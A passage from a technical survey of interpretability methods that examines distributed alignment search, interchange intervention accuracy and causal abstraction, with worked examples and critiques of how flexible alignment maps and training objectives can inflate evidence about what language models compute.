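| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.894 |

The best sizes are between one and five dimensions, but the curves are almost flat. Going from one dimension to the best size raises the score by 0.011 for GPT-2 and by at most 0.007 for the other models. In a similar sweep without swaps, the scores of these models at five dimensions had standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.028 across the parts of the data. One dimension is therefore about as good as five, and the drop in score at 32 is small enough that it may come from fitting more parameters to the same limited data.

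A bigger problem is that the language model never ran on the edited hidden states. The researchers extracted the states in advance and trained the rotation so that a swap would flip the prediction of a classifier that reads those states. The scores therefore measure how well a small subspace separates correct from incorrect answers, which is close to what a probe measures. They can't show how many dimensions the language model itself uses.

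In a different experiment, researchers added the direction found by a probe to the hidden states at layer 20 of Qwen2-7B-Instruct while it wrote its answers. Pushing the hidden states one way along this direction raised the error rate from 0.56 to 0.61, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.52. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. One direction was therefore enough to change the error rate, but only modestly, and the study marked answers right or wrong by their word overlap with reference answers.

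Cho and colleagues also tried to remove the variable, which helps show whether it is encoded elsewhere in the hidden state. One method removed the correctness signal by projecting out a direction, and the detector's AUC fell to about 0.5 in all five models. Another removed one predictive direction after another. After 32 rounds, the AUC was still 0.72 to 0.75 in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Cho and colleagues take the gradual decline as a sign that most of the signal lies in a few directions. But since a classifier still does this well after 32 directions are removed, information about correctness is not confined to five dimensions, even if the model uses only a few.

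The direction also does not represent correctness in general. The detector trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance, from 0.18 to 0.47, on HaluEval, a dataset of invented and accurate answers, and the directions for the two datasets were almost perpendicular. Training on several datasets together improved transfer to other question sets for the larger models. The detector's performance also depends on who wrote the answer. On multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.957 when Qwen2-7B read supplied answers but 0.688 when the model read its own.

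### When the algorithm fits only some inputs

Most scores in these studies fall between chance and perfect. The algorithm may be roughly right for all inputs, or right for some and wrong for others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses the second interpretation to build a more accurate description.

Its main example is a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it does without error. The researchers tested seven candidate algorithms, each with one intermediate variable: x, y or z alone, the sum of any two of them, or the sum of all three. They trained DAS for each algorithm at each of the 12 layers. The subspace had 256 of the 4,608 dimensions in the combined hidden states of the prompt's six tokens.

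Up to layer 4, swapping x, y and z separately worked well, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only swapping the full sum worked. In between, the scores changed gradually. The algorithm that adds x and y first did better than the two that start with a different pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use z while it processes y.

The sum of all three numbers scored perfectly at every layer, including the first, where the network had not yet computed it. As with BERT's word relations, a subspace that holds only the separate parts also passes this test, and the same applies to x + y in the early layers. A good score for x + y is evidence that the network has added the two numbers only if swapping x alone and swapping y alone both fail at that layer.

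The scores for x + y and for z are also closely connected. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, swapping z gives 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Reversing the roles and copying x + y from (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 9) also gives 3 + 9 = 12. Both algorithms require the same combination of parts, so their shared peak in the middle layers is closer to one finding than two.

No single algorithm with a partial sum fits the middle layers well, so the combined model divides the inputs among several algorithms. In an invented example, we test the x + y algorithm on four inputs, A to D, and get the following scores, where 0.5 means that the swap matches in only one direction.

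| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A and D | 1 |
| B and D | 0.5 |
| C and D | 0 |

The average is 4.5/6, or 0.75. If we require at least 0.90, we have to leave out D, and the other three inputs then score 1.00. We can try D with another algorithm, such as one that adds y and z first. If D fits none of the algorithms we try, we assign it to a model with no intermediate variable, which only maps inputs to outputs. That model is always accurate here because GPT-2 solves the task, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 solves it.

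At a threshold of 0.75, the x + y algorithm explains all four inputs, though not very accurately, while at 0.90 it explains three of them well. On the addition task and a second task in Boolean logic, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than single algorithms did at every required level of IIA.

Choosing inputs by their scores guarantees a higher score on those inputs, even if the matches are partly luck. Small groups are especially easy to fit, and a group with a single input has no pairs that could fail. To address this, the 2020 study of BERT calculated how often groups as large as the ones it found would arise by chance. Another check would be to swap the chosen inputs with new partners that weren't used in the selection.

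Finding a property of the input that predicts where an algorithm fails would be even more informative. In the quantity comparisons, one candidate is how nearly the number and unit cues cancel, since Qwen3-4B-Base makes most of its ordinary errors when they almost do. If its failed swaps also cluster there, researchers could predict where the exact-sum algorithm fails before running any swaps.

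## How flexible the alignment map may be

Every DAS result so far comes from rotating a hidden state before the swap. The rotation is one choice of alignment map, which can be any invertible function under the definition of a distributed interchange intervention. A researcher could instead use a nonlinear neural network, provided that a second computation undoes it exactly.

Geiger and colleagues used rotations because non-linear maps are harder to train and to implement efficiently. They also thought that finding a variable was unlikely to require a non-linear map, since networks connect their layers through linear weights. They accepted that if a network stores a variable on a curved surface, a rotation can't isolate it and IIA will stay below 100%. An invertible neural network might succeed in that case, but they left that possibility to later work.

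A flexible map could compute the algorithm's variable itself and then produce whatever hidden state leads to the right answer. IIA would then be high even if the network never used the variable.

### Controls with random weights and random rotations

Even a rotation might create an effect instead of finding one. To test this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on feed-forward networks with random weights, which perform at chance (50%) on hierarchical equality. The networks took 16 numbers as input and had hidden layers of different widths. Training the rotation did not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

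They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The results for small networks support this, but those for wide networks count against it. Each neuron in an untrained layer computes a random function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough random functions can approximate almost any function, including "the first two objects are equal". A rotation consists of weighted sums, so in a wide enough layer it could compute a variable that the network never learned. The number of free parameters also grows quickly with width, from 64 for a subspace that takes up half of a 16-neuron layer to 262,144 for half of a 1,024-neuron layer.

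The random-weights control matters more for language models because their layers are wide. In the Alpaca study, the search reached an IIA of 69% on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, about three points above the 66% that always guessing the most frequent label would have scored. The same network scored 0% in the transfer tests, far below guessing in a task with two answers, probably because the edited network no longer produced either answer word.

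The study's other control was a random rotation, which scored 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the learned one. This shows that an arbitrary subspace doesn't work, but not whether training the rotation found a variable already in the network or created one, because a random rotation isn't trained. Training a rotation on an untrained network tests for this directly, and the result on LLaMA-7B was reassuring. Neither control covers maps more flexible than a rotation.

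### An algorithm that no rotation can align

The small "p and q" network shows what a more flexible map can do. Its output is O = H1 + H2 − 1.8, and it answers T when O is above zero. An odd algorithm for the same task has one intermediate variable, V, which records whether p and q are equal, and its output is "V and p". This is right for all four inputs, because p and q are both true exactly when they are equal and p is true. But the network only adds weighted copies of p and q and compares the total with a threshold, without computing whether they are equal.

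With (T, F) as the base, O is −0.52. Because p is true on the base, the counterfactual label is the source's value of V. The sources (F, F) and (T, T) should therefore change the answer to T, and (F, T) should leave it at F.

No rotation can do this. A swap after a rotation changes O by a linear function of the difference between the source and base states. In this network, the difference for the source (F, T) is the sum of the differences for (F, F) and (T, T). Each of those two sources must raise O by more than 0.52, so (F, T) raises it by more than 1.04 and the network wrongly outputs T. The argument holds for subspaces of any size and for every invertible matrix.

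If the map doesn't have to be linear, an alignment is easy to write down. We can number the inputs (F, F), (F, T), (T, F) and (T, T) from 1 to 4 and have the map send the hidden state of input i to the coordinates (i, i). The first coordinate stands for V and the second for everything else. With base 3 and source 1, the swap gives (1, 3). None of the four inputs produces these coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state the inverse map returns for them. The algorithm's answer for this swap is T, so we pick any unused state with O above zero.

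| Source | V on the source | Coordinates after the swap | Hidden state (H1, H2) we assign | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (F, F) | T | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 0.20 | T |
| (F, T) | F | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | −0.80 | F |
| (T, F) | F | (3, 3) | (0.94, 0.34), the base's own | −0.52 | F |
| (T, T) | T | (4, 3) | (2, 1) | 1.20 | T |

The same procedure handles the other three bases, so all 16 swaps give the counterfactual label and IIA is 100%. But the first coordinate holds only an input's number, from which anyone could look up V. The inverse map encodes the answer to every swap, and the network contributes only its final threshold.

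### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a map exists for almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Countable inputs: the possible inputs can be listed one after another. This is true of all texts and of all digital images of a given size, but not of inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
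- Distinct hidden states: two different inputs never produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- Reachable outputs: at every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that makes the network give it, without a tie.
- Enough room: the network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
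- A correct network: the network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly drawn weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network, in ten repetitions, and found no two with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to produce every word in its vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

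The proof builds the map one layer at a time.

1. Give each variable one coordinate in some layer, following the algorithm's order, and leave at least one coordinate in every layer unassigned.
2. List all the hidden states that can reach this layer, from ordinary runs and from runs with swaps in earlier layers. Give each state a number of its own in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, so it determines the variable's value. The unassigned coordinate carries the same information on to later layers.
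3. List the new combinations of coordinates that swaps in this layer can produce. The algorithm determines the right output for each one.
4. For each combination, choose an unused hidden state from which the rest of the network gives that output, and let the inverse map return it.
5. Move to the next layer and repeat.

Step 4 always has an unused hidden state available. If one hidden state makes the network give an answer by a clear margin, so do all the states close enough to it, because small changes to a hidden state make only small changes to the output. Each answer therefore has uncountably many hidden states, while the assumptions ensure that there are at most countably many combinations.

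The theorem applies only to algorithms that give the right answers, because the algorithm and network must already agree without interventions. It covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, but not interventions that set a variable to an arbitrary number. It also doesn't imply that rotations can align every algorithm with every network, and the "p and q" example is a counterexample to that.

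Its proof also uses a single coordinate per variable. Researchers often take a small subspace as a sign that they have found something specific, but the size of the subspace is not evidence of this when the map is unrestricted.

Sutter and colleagues stress that this proof shows only that such a map exists, and they describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The map has to contain complete information about the hidden states and the rest of the network, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to learn it from a limited number of swaps. Experiments are needed to determine whether trainable maps come close to it.

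### Stronger maps on the equality task

Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with a three-layer network of 16 neurons per layer and three types of alignment map. The simplest leaves the hidden state unchanged and assigns neurons to each variable one at a time, choosing those that most reduce the loss. The next is the usual rotation. The most flexible is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which splits the hidden state in half and adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes this step, so a RevNet is invertible however many layers it has. Its complexity depends on its depth and width.

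Selecting neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, the two equality relations were easy to align in the first layer and much harder in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The RevNet results alone would give no reason to think that the relations merge into the answer in later layers.

The researchers also trained maps for both relations on the first layer while the network was learning the task. On the untrained network, the most complex map already had an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps caught up only as the network learned. A complex map can therefore reach an IIA of 80% even if the network has learned nothing about the task.

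For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, every map reached an IIA of only about 0.5. The theorem implies that a perfect alignment exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why the maps failed. With 1.28 million training swaps, the RevNet's IIA did not exceed 0.55 even on those swaps. With only 1,000, its IIA on them was over 0.99. The RevNet had enough capacity to memorise the small set but not to learn the full task.

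The spacing of the hidden states helps explain this failure. In layer 1, the two closest hidden states in the sample were 0.0006 apart, while the two closest with different values for the equality relations were 0.011 apart. States with the same relation values lie close together, so a map has to magnify tiny differences to recover which objects were in the input. This partly supports the original conclusion that these networks encode relations and not objects. The failure also shows that a RevNet of limited size can't align everything, although it can align far more than the network has learned.

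### Language models that can't do the task

The larger experiment used indirect object identification, the name-completion task from InterpBench, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one variable records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The example has Juana, Kristi, Kristi, the start of ABBA, so the algorithm answers with the first name, Juana. The networks were Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and the swaps took place in the middle layer.

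Only the two larger models learn this task, but with an eight-layer RevNet as the alignment map, alignment was perfect for untrained models of all four sizes. An untrained model has not learned who gives and who receives, but its hidden states preserve the words of the prompt in scrambled form. The map can extract these words and return a state that leads to the right name.

The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models were harder to align than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training left the trained models' hidden states pointing in similar directions, which made the information harder for the map to reach. If so, the score from a powerful map measures how accessible the input is and depends little on how the model uses it.

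They also tracked the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Near-perfect, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only at the end, following the model's own accuracy |

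As the model learns, a simpler map is enough for a perfect alignment. We would expect this if the map has to supply whatever part of the algorithm the model lacks.

The theorem assumed that the network solves the task, yet these alignments succeed even when it doesn't. The assumption is needed for runs without a real swap. If the base and source are the same input, the map and its inverse cancel out, leaving the network's own answer, right or wrong. If the inputs differ, the swap usually creates coordinates that no ordinary run produces, and a flexible map can send these anywhere. IIA on such pairs can therefore be perfect even if the network does the task poorly in ordinary runs.

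Sutter and colleagues suspect that rotations too may "learn the task", because in some cases a rotation's IIA exceeded the model's accuracy. An IIA above the model's accuracy doesn't prove this, since a swap can also correct an error, as it did on Alpaca. The next section looks at how a linear subspace can have a larger effect than it has in ordinary runs.

### Linearity as a claim about networks

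Sutter and colleagues describe their result as a dilemma. A researcher who restricts the alignment map to rotations may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but without that restriction causal abstraction "becomes vacuous". No principle determines how complex the map should be allowed to be.

One reply is to treat linearity as a substantive hypothesis about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three such hypotheses: individual neurons carry the information, as the early searches over groups of neurons assumed; it lies in linear subspaces, as DAS assumes; or it may lie in arbitrary non-linear structures. On this view, a high IIA from a rotation supports a claim that could be wrong, that the variable lies in a linear subspace and that changing it there changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

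The evidence on how often the hypothesis holds is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and that recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. DAS can still handle the circle, because a two-dimensional subspace contains all of it, and swapping that subspace replaces one day with another. A rotation can't handle a variable that no fixed set of directions separates from the rest of the state, such as "p equals q" in the small network.

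The Pythia results seem to favour the linear hypothesis, because the rotation's score follows the model's own accuracy and the scores of complex maps don't. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Part of the difficulty is that a method that assumes linear storage can't easily test whether storage is linear.

Researchers who used probes had the same problem. A complex probe can learn to compute a variable that the network doesn't represent, while a simple probe may miss a variable that the network does represent. They proposed several remedies, including control tasks with arbitrary labels, plots of accuracy against complexity, and measures of how much information it takes to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues say that none of these settled the argument. They advise researchers to decide case by case, using linear maps where there is reason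 to think that a feature is linear and otherwise expecting to report some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

Testing an alignment map on an untrained copy of the network is a partial check on whether the map is too flexible. An eight-layer RevNet aligns the 410-million-parameter Pythia model equally well before and after training, so its score isn't evidence of what the model learned. A rotation aligns the model well only after training. We could therefore reject any map that succeeds on an untrained copy. But a map that passes this check may still be too flexible, because a trained network may offer more structure for it to exploit than a random one does.

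### Which mappings count as an implementation

Philosophers of mind faced a version of this problem decades earlier. An early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the states of the computation and change in step with them. Critics responded with objections known as triviality arguments, which say that if any mapping is allowed, one can label the successive states of almost anything, even a wall, so that it seems to run a program. David Chalmers responded with a stricter condition, that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation.

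Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to make that condition precise. They also show that, in their framework, any one-to-one redescription of a model's variables, which they call a translation, preserves all the model's causal facts as long as the interventions are redescribed too.

Their example resembles the equality task. One circuit computes whether the first two inputs match (B1) and whether the last two match (B2), then outputs whether B1 equals B2. Another circuit computes B1 and the final answer, D, directly from the inputs, then copies D to the output. It has no variable for B2, but we can calculate B2 by checking whether B1 equals D.

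| B1 | D | B2, calculated as "B1 equals D" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pair of values for B1 and D corresponds to exactly one pair for B1 and B2, so the second circuit translates into the first. Holding B2 at 1 in the translated circuit is equivalent to making D copy B1 in the second circuit, which is a more complex intervention than holding a variable at a constant.

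This gives another possible reading of the equality results in layer 3. By then the network might store the left relation and the answer, and a RevNet could calculate the right relation from them non-linearly. The distances between hidden states fit this reading. In layer 3, the closest states with different relation values were 0.015 apart, about 45 times the smallest distance between any two states, so the relations had not disappeared. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish a RevNet that re-expresses this remaining information from a map that computes the relations from scratch, as some map must have done for the untrained network.

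Geiger, Harding and Icard closely link the choice of admissible mappings to claims about representation. On the accounts they discuss, an internal state represents something partly because of its causal role in the computation the system carries out. If we admit more mappings, a system counts as carrying out more computations, and its states would represent more things. They argue that these questions are best studied in the context of generalisation and prediction.

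On that approach, a mapping is justified by predicting what the network will do in cases that were not used to choose it. The map in the "p and q" example fails this test because it only lists an answer for each of the 16 swaps and does not predict the result of a new one. The 20-degree rotation found earlier, by contrast, follows from a rule about two directions.

### Alignment maps on unseen inputs

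Testing an alignment map on unseen inputs is a stricter check when those inputs differ more from the training inputs. The RevNets that aligned untrained Pythia models also scored well on unseen test sentences, so an ordinary held-out set did not reveal the problem. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with test names that never appeared in the training set. The learned map failed to generalise, with low IIA on the test set.

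The variable in that algorithm is the order of the names, which doesn't depend on what the names are. A map that had isolated the order should have worked for new names. The map's failure on new names suggests that it had learned to turn particular names into particular outputs.

The new-bracket test on Alpaca, which the learned rotation passed, was of the same kind. A good test varies something that the hypothesised variable ignores, such as a name or the position of a bracket, and checks whether interventions through the same map still produce the counterfactual labels.

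Such a test can also reject a correct algorithm. A network might encode the order of names differently for common and rare names, in which case a map fitted to common names would fail on rare ones. Training a new map on the rare names would help distinguish this from a map that had memorised its inputs, provided the map was too simple to align an untrained copy of the network.

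## How the training objective affects the measured effect

In published results, swapping a subspace learned by DAS often changes the output more than swapping the whole hidden state, even though the subspace is only part of that state. On *CausalGym*, a benchmark of grammatical sentence pairs, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as swapping the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, investigate whether this excess comes from the network or from the way DAS trains its subspace.

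Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every learned swap with whole-state patching, which copies the source's entire state at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect can come only from what the network computed at that site. By contrast, benchmarks usually list it as one baseline among several.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Their explanation starts with one pair of inputs. Let Δ be the source's state minus the base's state. The output score is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and w is its gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each coordinate of the state. To first order, which means treating the score as a linear function of the state, whole-state patching changes the score by w · Δ. A swap along one direction d of length 1 adds only the part of Δ that lies along d, so its effect is

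e(d) = (d · Δ) × (w · d)

A full set of perpendicular directions splits Δ into parts that add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of Δ. One part can have a larger effect than Δ only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign.

For example, let Δ = (1, 1) and w = (2, −1).

| What the swap copies | Change in the state | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 1) | 1 |
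| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Best single direction, (0.99, 0.16) | (1.13, 0.18) | 2.08 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best one | (−0.13, 0.82) | −1.08 |

The best direction lies halfway between the directions of Δ and w. Swapping along it raises the first coordinate by 1.13, although the source's value is 1 higher than the base's. The direction tilts slightly towards the second coordinate, so some of the difference in the second coordinate adds to the change in the first.

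DAS fits one direction d to many pairs, so the average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of the symmetric part of wΔᵀ over the pairs. The sum of M's eigenvalues is the average effect of whole-state patching, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect any single direction can have.

Copying one direction can change the output more than copying the whole state, and this isn't always a fault. In the small "p and q" network, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying the whole state raises the output O from −1.20 to −0.52, a change of 0.68. Copying only p, along its own direction at 20 degrees, raises O by 1.28, because it leaves out the swap of q, which would lower O by 0.60. The algorithm predicts this larger effect, since p and q are separate variables and the source differs from the base in both.

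For this pair, the largest effect is 1.34, at 10 degrees, which is not the direction that holds p. Cross-entropy over all 32 swaps also favoured roughly this angle.

Whole-state patching is a fair reference only if the answer for the source input is also the counterfactual label, as when two sentences differ only in the number of the subject. On RAVEL, where a swap has to change a city's country and leave its other attributes alone, copying the whole state should fail. Tanyel and Ayvaz use only tasks in which the counterfactual label is the source input's next word.

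### What changing only the objective did

Patching the whole of the last state before the output has the same effect as replacing the whole input, because the output depends on the input only through this state. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect, T, and express other effects as multiples of it.

They trained one-dimensional DAS at this state on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When DAS was trained with cross-entropy, its effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 task-model combinations they kept. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T.

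They then trained from the same random starting directions with a different loss, the squared difference between the effect of the swap and the total effect of that pair. With this loss, DAS ended up a median of 3.0% from T. The network, the data and the kind of swap were the same, so the choice of loss accounts for most of the excess.

On tasks with only two possible answers, we can predict the size of the largest possible excess before training. If θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads, the largest effect of a single direction is

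½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. In the example with Δ = (1, 1), θ is about 72 degrees and the formula gives 2.08. In the thirteen models without a cap on their output scores, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which would allow an effect of about 3.3 times T. The prediction was within a median of 2.1% to 5.6% of the measured maximum for each model. The excess would vanish at an angle of zero, but most of the change in the state is perpendicular to the direction that the output reads.

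Another possible explanation is that DAS isolates a variable that whole-state patching mixes with something else. *CausalGym*'s pairs for number agreement often change the noun as well as its number, for instance from "minister" to "senators". If the new noun made the base's verb form more likely, whole-state patching would look too weak. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and the median effect of DAS was 1.20 to 2.14 times T, almost the same as the 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs.

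In almost all cases where a one-dimensional subspace exceeded T, subspaces of 2 to 64 dimensions did too. On indirect object identification with twenty names, no single direction exceeded T in any model, but DAS with 16 or more dimensions always did.

### Effects at sites the network does not use

At most other sites, whole-state patching produces only part of the total effect, so its effect has to be measured at each one. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it on 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could affect.

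For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" with a judgement such as "great". With a negative review as the source, patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 changes the score by 0.09 times T, while swapping along the DAS direction changes it by 0.86 times T.

Nearly all of this difference depends on attention, the mechanism that sets how much information each token takes from the others. The state above "cherished" affects both what information the last word takes from that position and how much weight the position gets. The DAS direction raises the weight. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values in the base run, the effect of DAS fell from 0.86 to 0.09. Across all sites, holding these weights fixed removed 58% of the summed excess of DAS but only about 10% of the summed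 effect of whole-state patching.

DAS also changed the output at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence at the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T and nine in ten below 0.43T. Still, a map of DAS effects alone would mark these sites as places where the network uses the variable.

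The squared-error loss helped less here when its target was the total effect. The learned effects were a median of 0.09 times T above the effect of whole-state patching, compared with 0.11 times T for cross-entropy. When the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the learned effects were close to that value.

Several directions can have the same effect, so reaching a target effect doesn't show that DAS has found the right one. In the example with Δ = (1, 1) and w = (2, −1), swapping along either Δ or w changes the score by exactly 1.

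### Published scores compared with the whole state

On *CausalGym*, the median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state patching score was between 2.1 and 3.1 for every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's released code mixes up the token positions of the base and the source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this error, DAS still scored highest, but probes and the difference between class averages scored close to whole-state patching on these tasks, so the published gap between DAS and the simpler methods was partly due to the error.

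*CausalGym* also reports results with the control-task score subtracted. After this subtraction, DAS scores higher than whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes. The benchmark's ranking therefore shows that DAS changes the output most, but not that it locates grammatical features best.

Tanyel and Ayvaz did confirm one of *CausalGym*'s conclusions. When they rebuilt its map of how Pythia-1b links words such as "no" and "ever", the sites where patching the whole state had a large effect matched the published path. DAS also had effects at the token "no" in later layers, where whole-state patching had almost none.

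In another published result (Tigges et al., 2024), a one-dimensional DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the same code from three random starts and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%. That range includes 100%, so the published excess could be due to chance.

IIA hides some of the excess because it measures only whether the answer matches. If whole-state patching already gives the right answer, a swap that moves the score three times as far gets the same IIA. But a larger change in the score can turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is one way a linear subspace can have an IIA above the network's own accuracy. DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 sites inside the network, and its accuracy was also significantly higher at 8,800 of them, with medians of 0.33 for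 DAS and 0.16 for whole-state patching.

### The dormant pathway dispute

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued earlier, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that DAS can create a variable instead of finding one. Their example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output. Its three hidden neurons, H1, H2 and H3, hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 2 × H2 + H3.

H3 carries the signal. H1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call H2 dormant because it is always zero on real inputs, although changing it would change the output.

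Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping H1 or H2 alone doesn't change the output. But a swap along the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes H2 from 0 to 2 and gives the base the hidden state (3, 2, 1).

1. The source's state minus the base's state is (4, 0, 4), and its part along the direction is (2, 2, 0).
2. Adding this part to the base gives (3, 2, 1).
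3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as after a swap of H3.

The direction combines the variation in H1 with the influence of H2. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would suggest that this direction represents x, but the network passes no information through H2 on ordinary inputs.

In this network, whole-state patching also gives 5, so comparing effect sizes wouldn't expose the bad direction. Another check is to split a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part in the null space of that layer's weights, then swap only along the first part. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on variation in the null space.

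Makelov and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Each pair of prompts differed only in the order of two names, and the swap should make the model choose the wrong name. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP block in layer 8 makes no significant contribution. The researchers trained one DAS direction on that block's neurons and another on the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, after layer 8.

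The second column below gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

| State swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, whole state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP block, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block, only the part the next weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
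| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP block, most of the direction's effect disappears when the part that the next weights ignore is removed, and copying the block's whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is not evidence of what the block learned. The residual stream direction passes the removal test, and it is similar to the direction that the later attention heads respond to most (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

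Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts. In GPT2-XL, swapping activations along a DAS direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but copying the block's whole activation had a negligible effect. They show that this kind of swap is closely related to a common method of editing facts, which changes an MLP block's weights. This could explain why such edits also work in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

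Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that hidden states naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a good direction can include some of that variation and fail the test. In their example, H3 in the three-neuron network, the part of the direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the base 1 and the source 5, a swap along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so H3 fails the test.

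This result depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the subspace the vector spans, which requires a length of 1. Rescaled to that length, the vector gives 5 and H3 passes. However, the bad direction passes too, because the output reads only one direction and the rescaled vector is the same for both. Without rescaling, the bad direction gives 2.6, which is better than H3. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this small network. The argument is weaker for GPT-2 Small, where the next weights can read up to 768 directions.

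Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. But in GPT-2 Small, such a rotation would have to mix neurons from different components.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the MLP block flips at most 4.2% of the answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They would treat such a low IIA as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their paper by arguing that several components usually carry the same signal, so one component that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

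The comparison with patching the whole block matters more than whether the DAS result is called an "illusion". Whole-state patching shows that GPT-2 Small doesn't pass the position through this block on these prompts. The DAS direction shows that an edit to the block could make it do so. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure, which is a reasonable description of the DAS result. But a hypothesised algorithm is normally a claim about ordinary runs, so the whole-state result is the relevant one for that claim.

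### Departures from natural states

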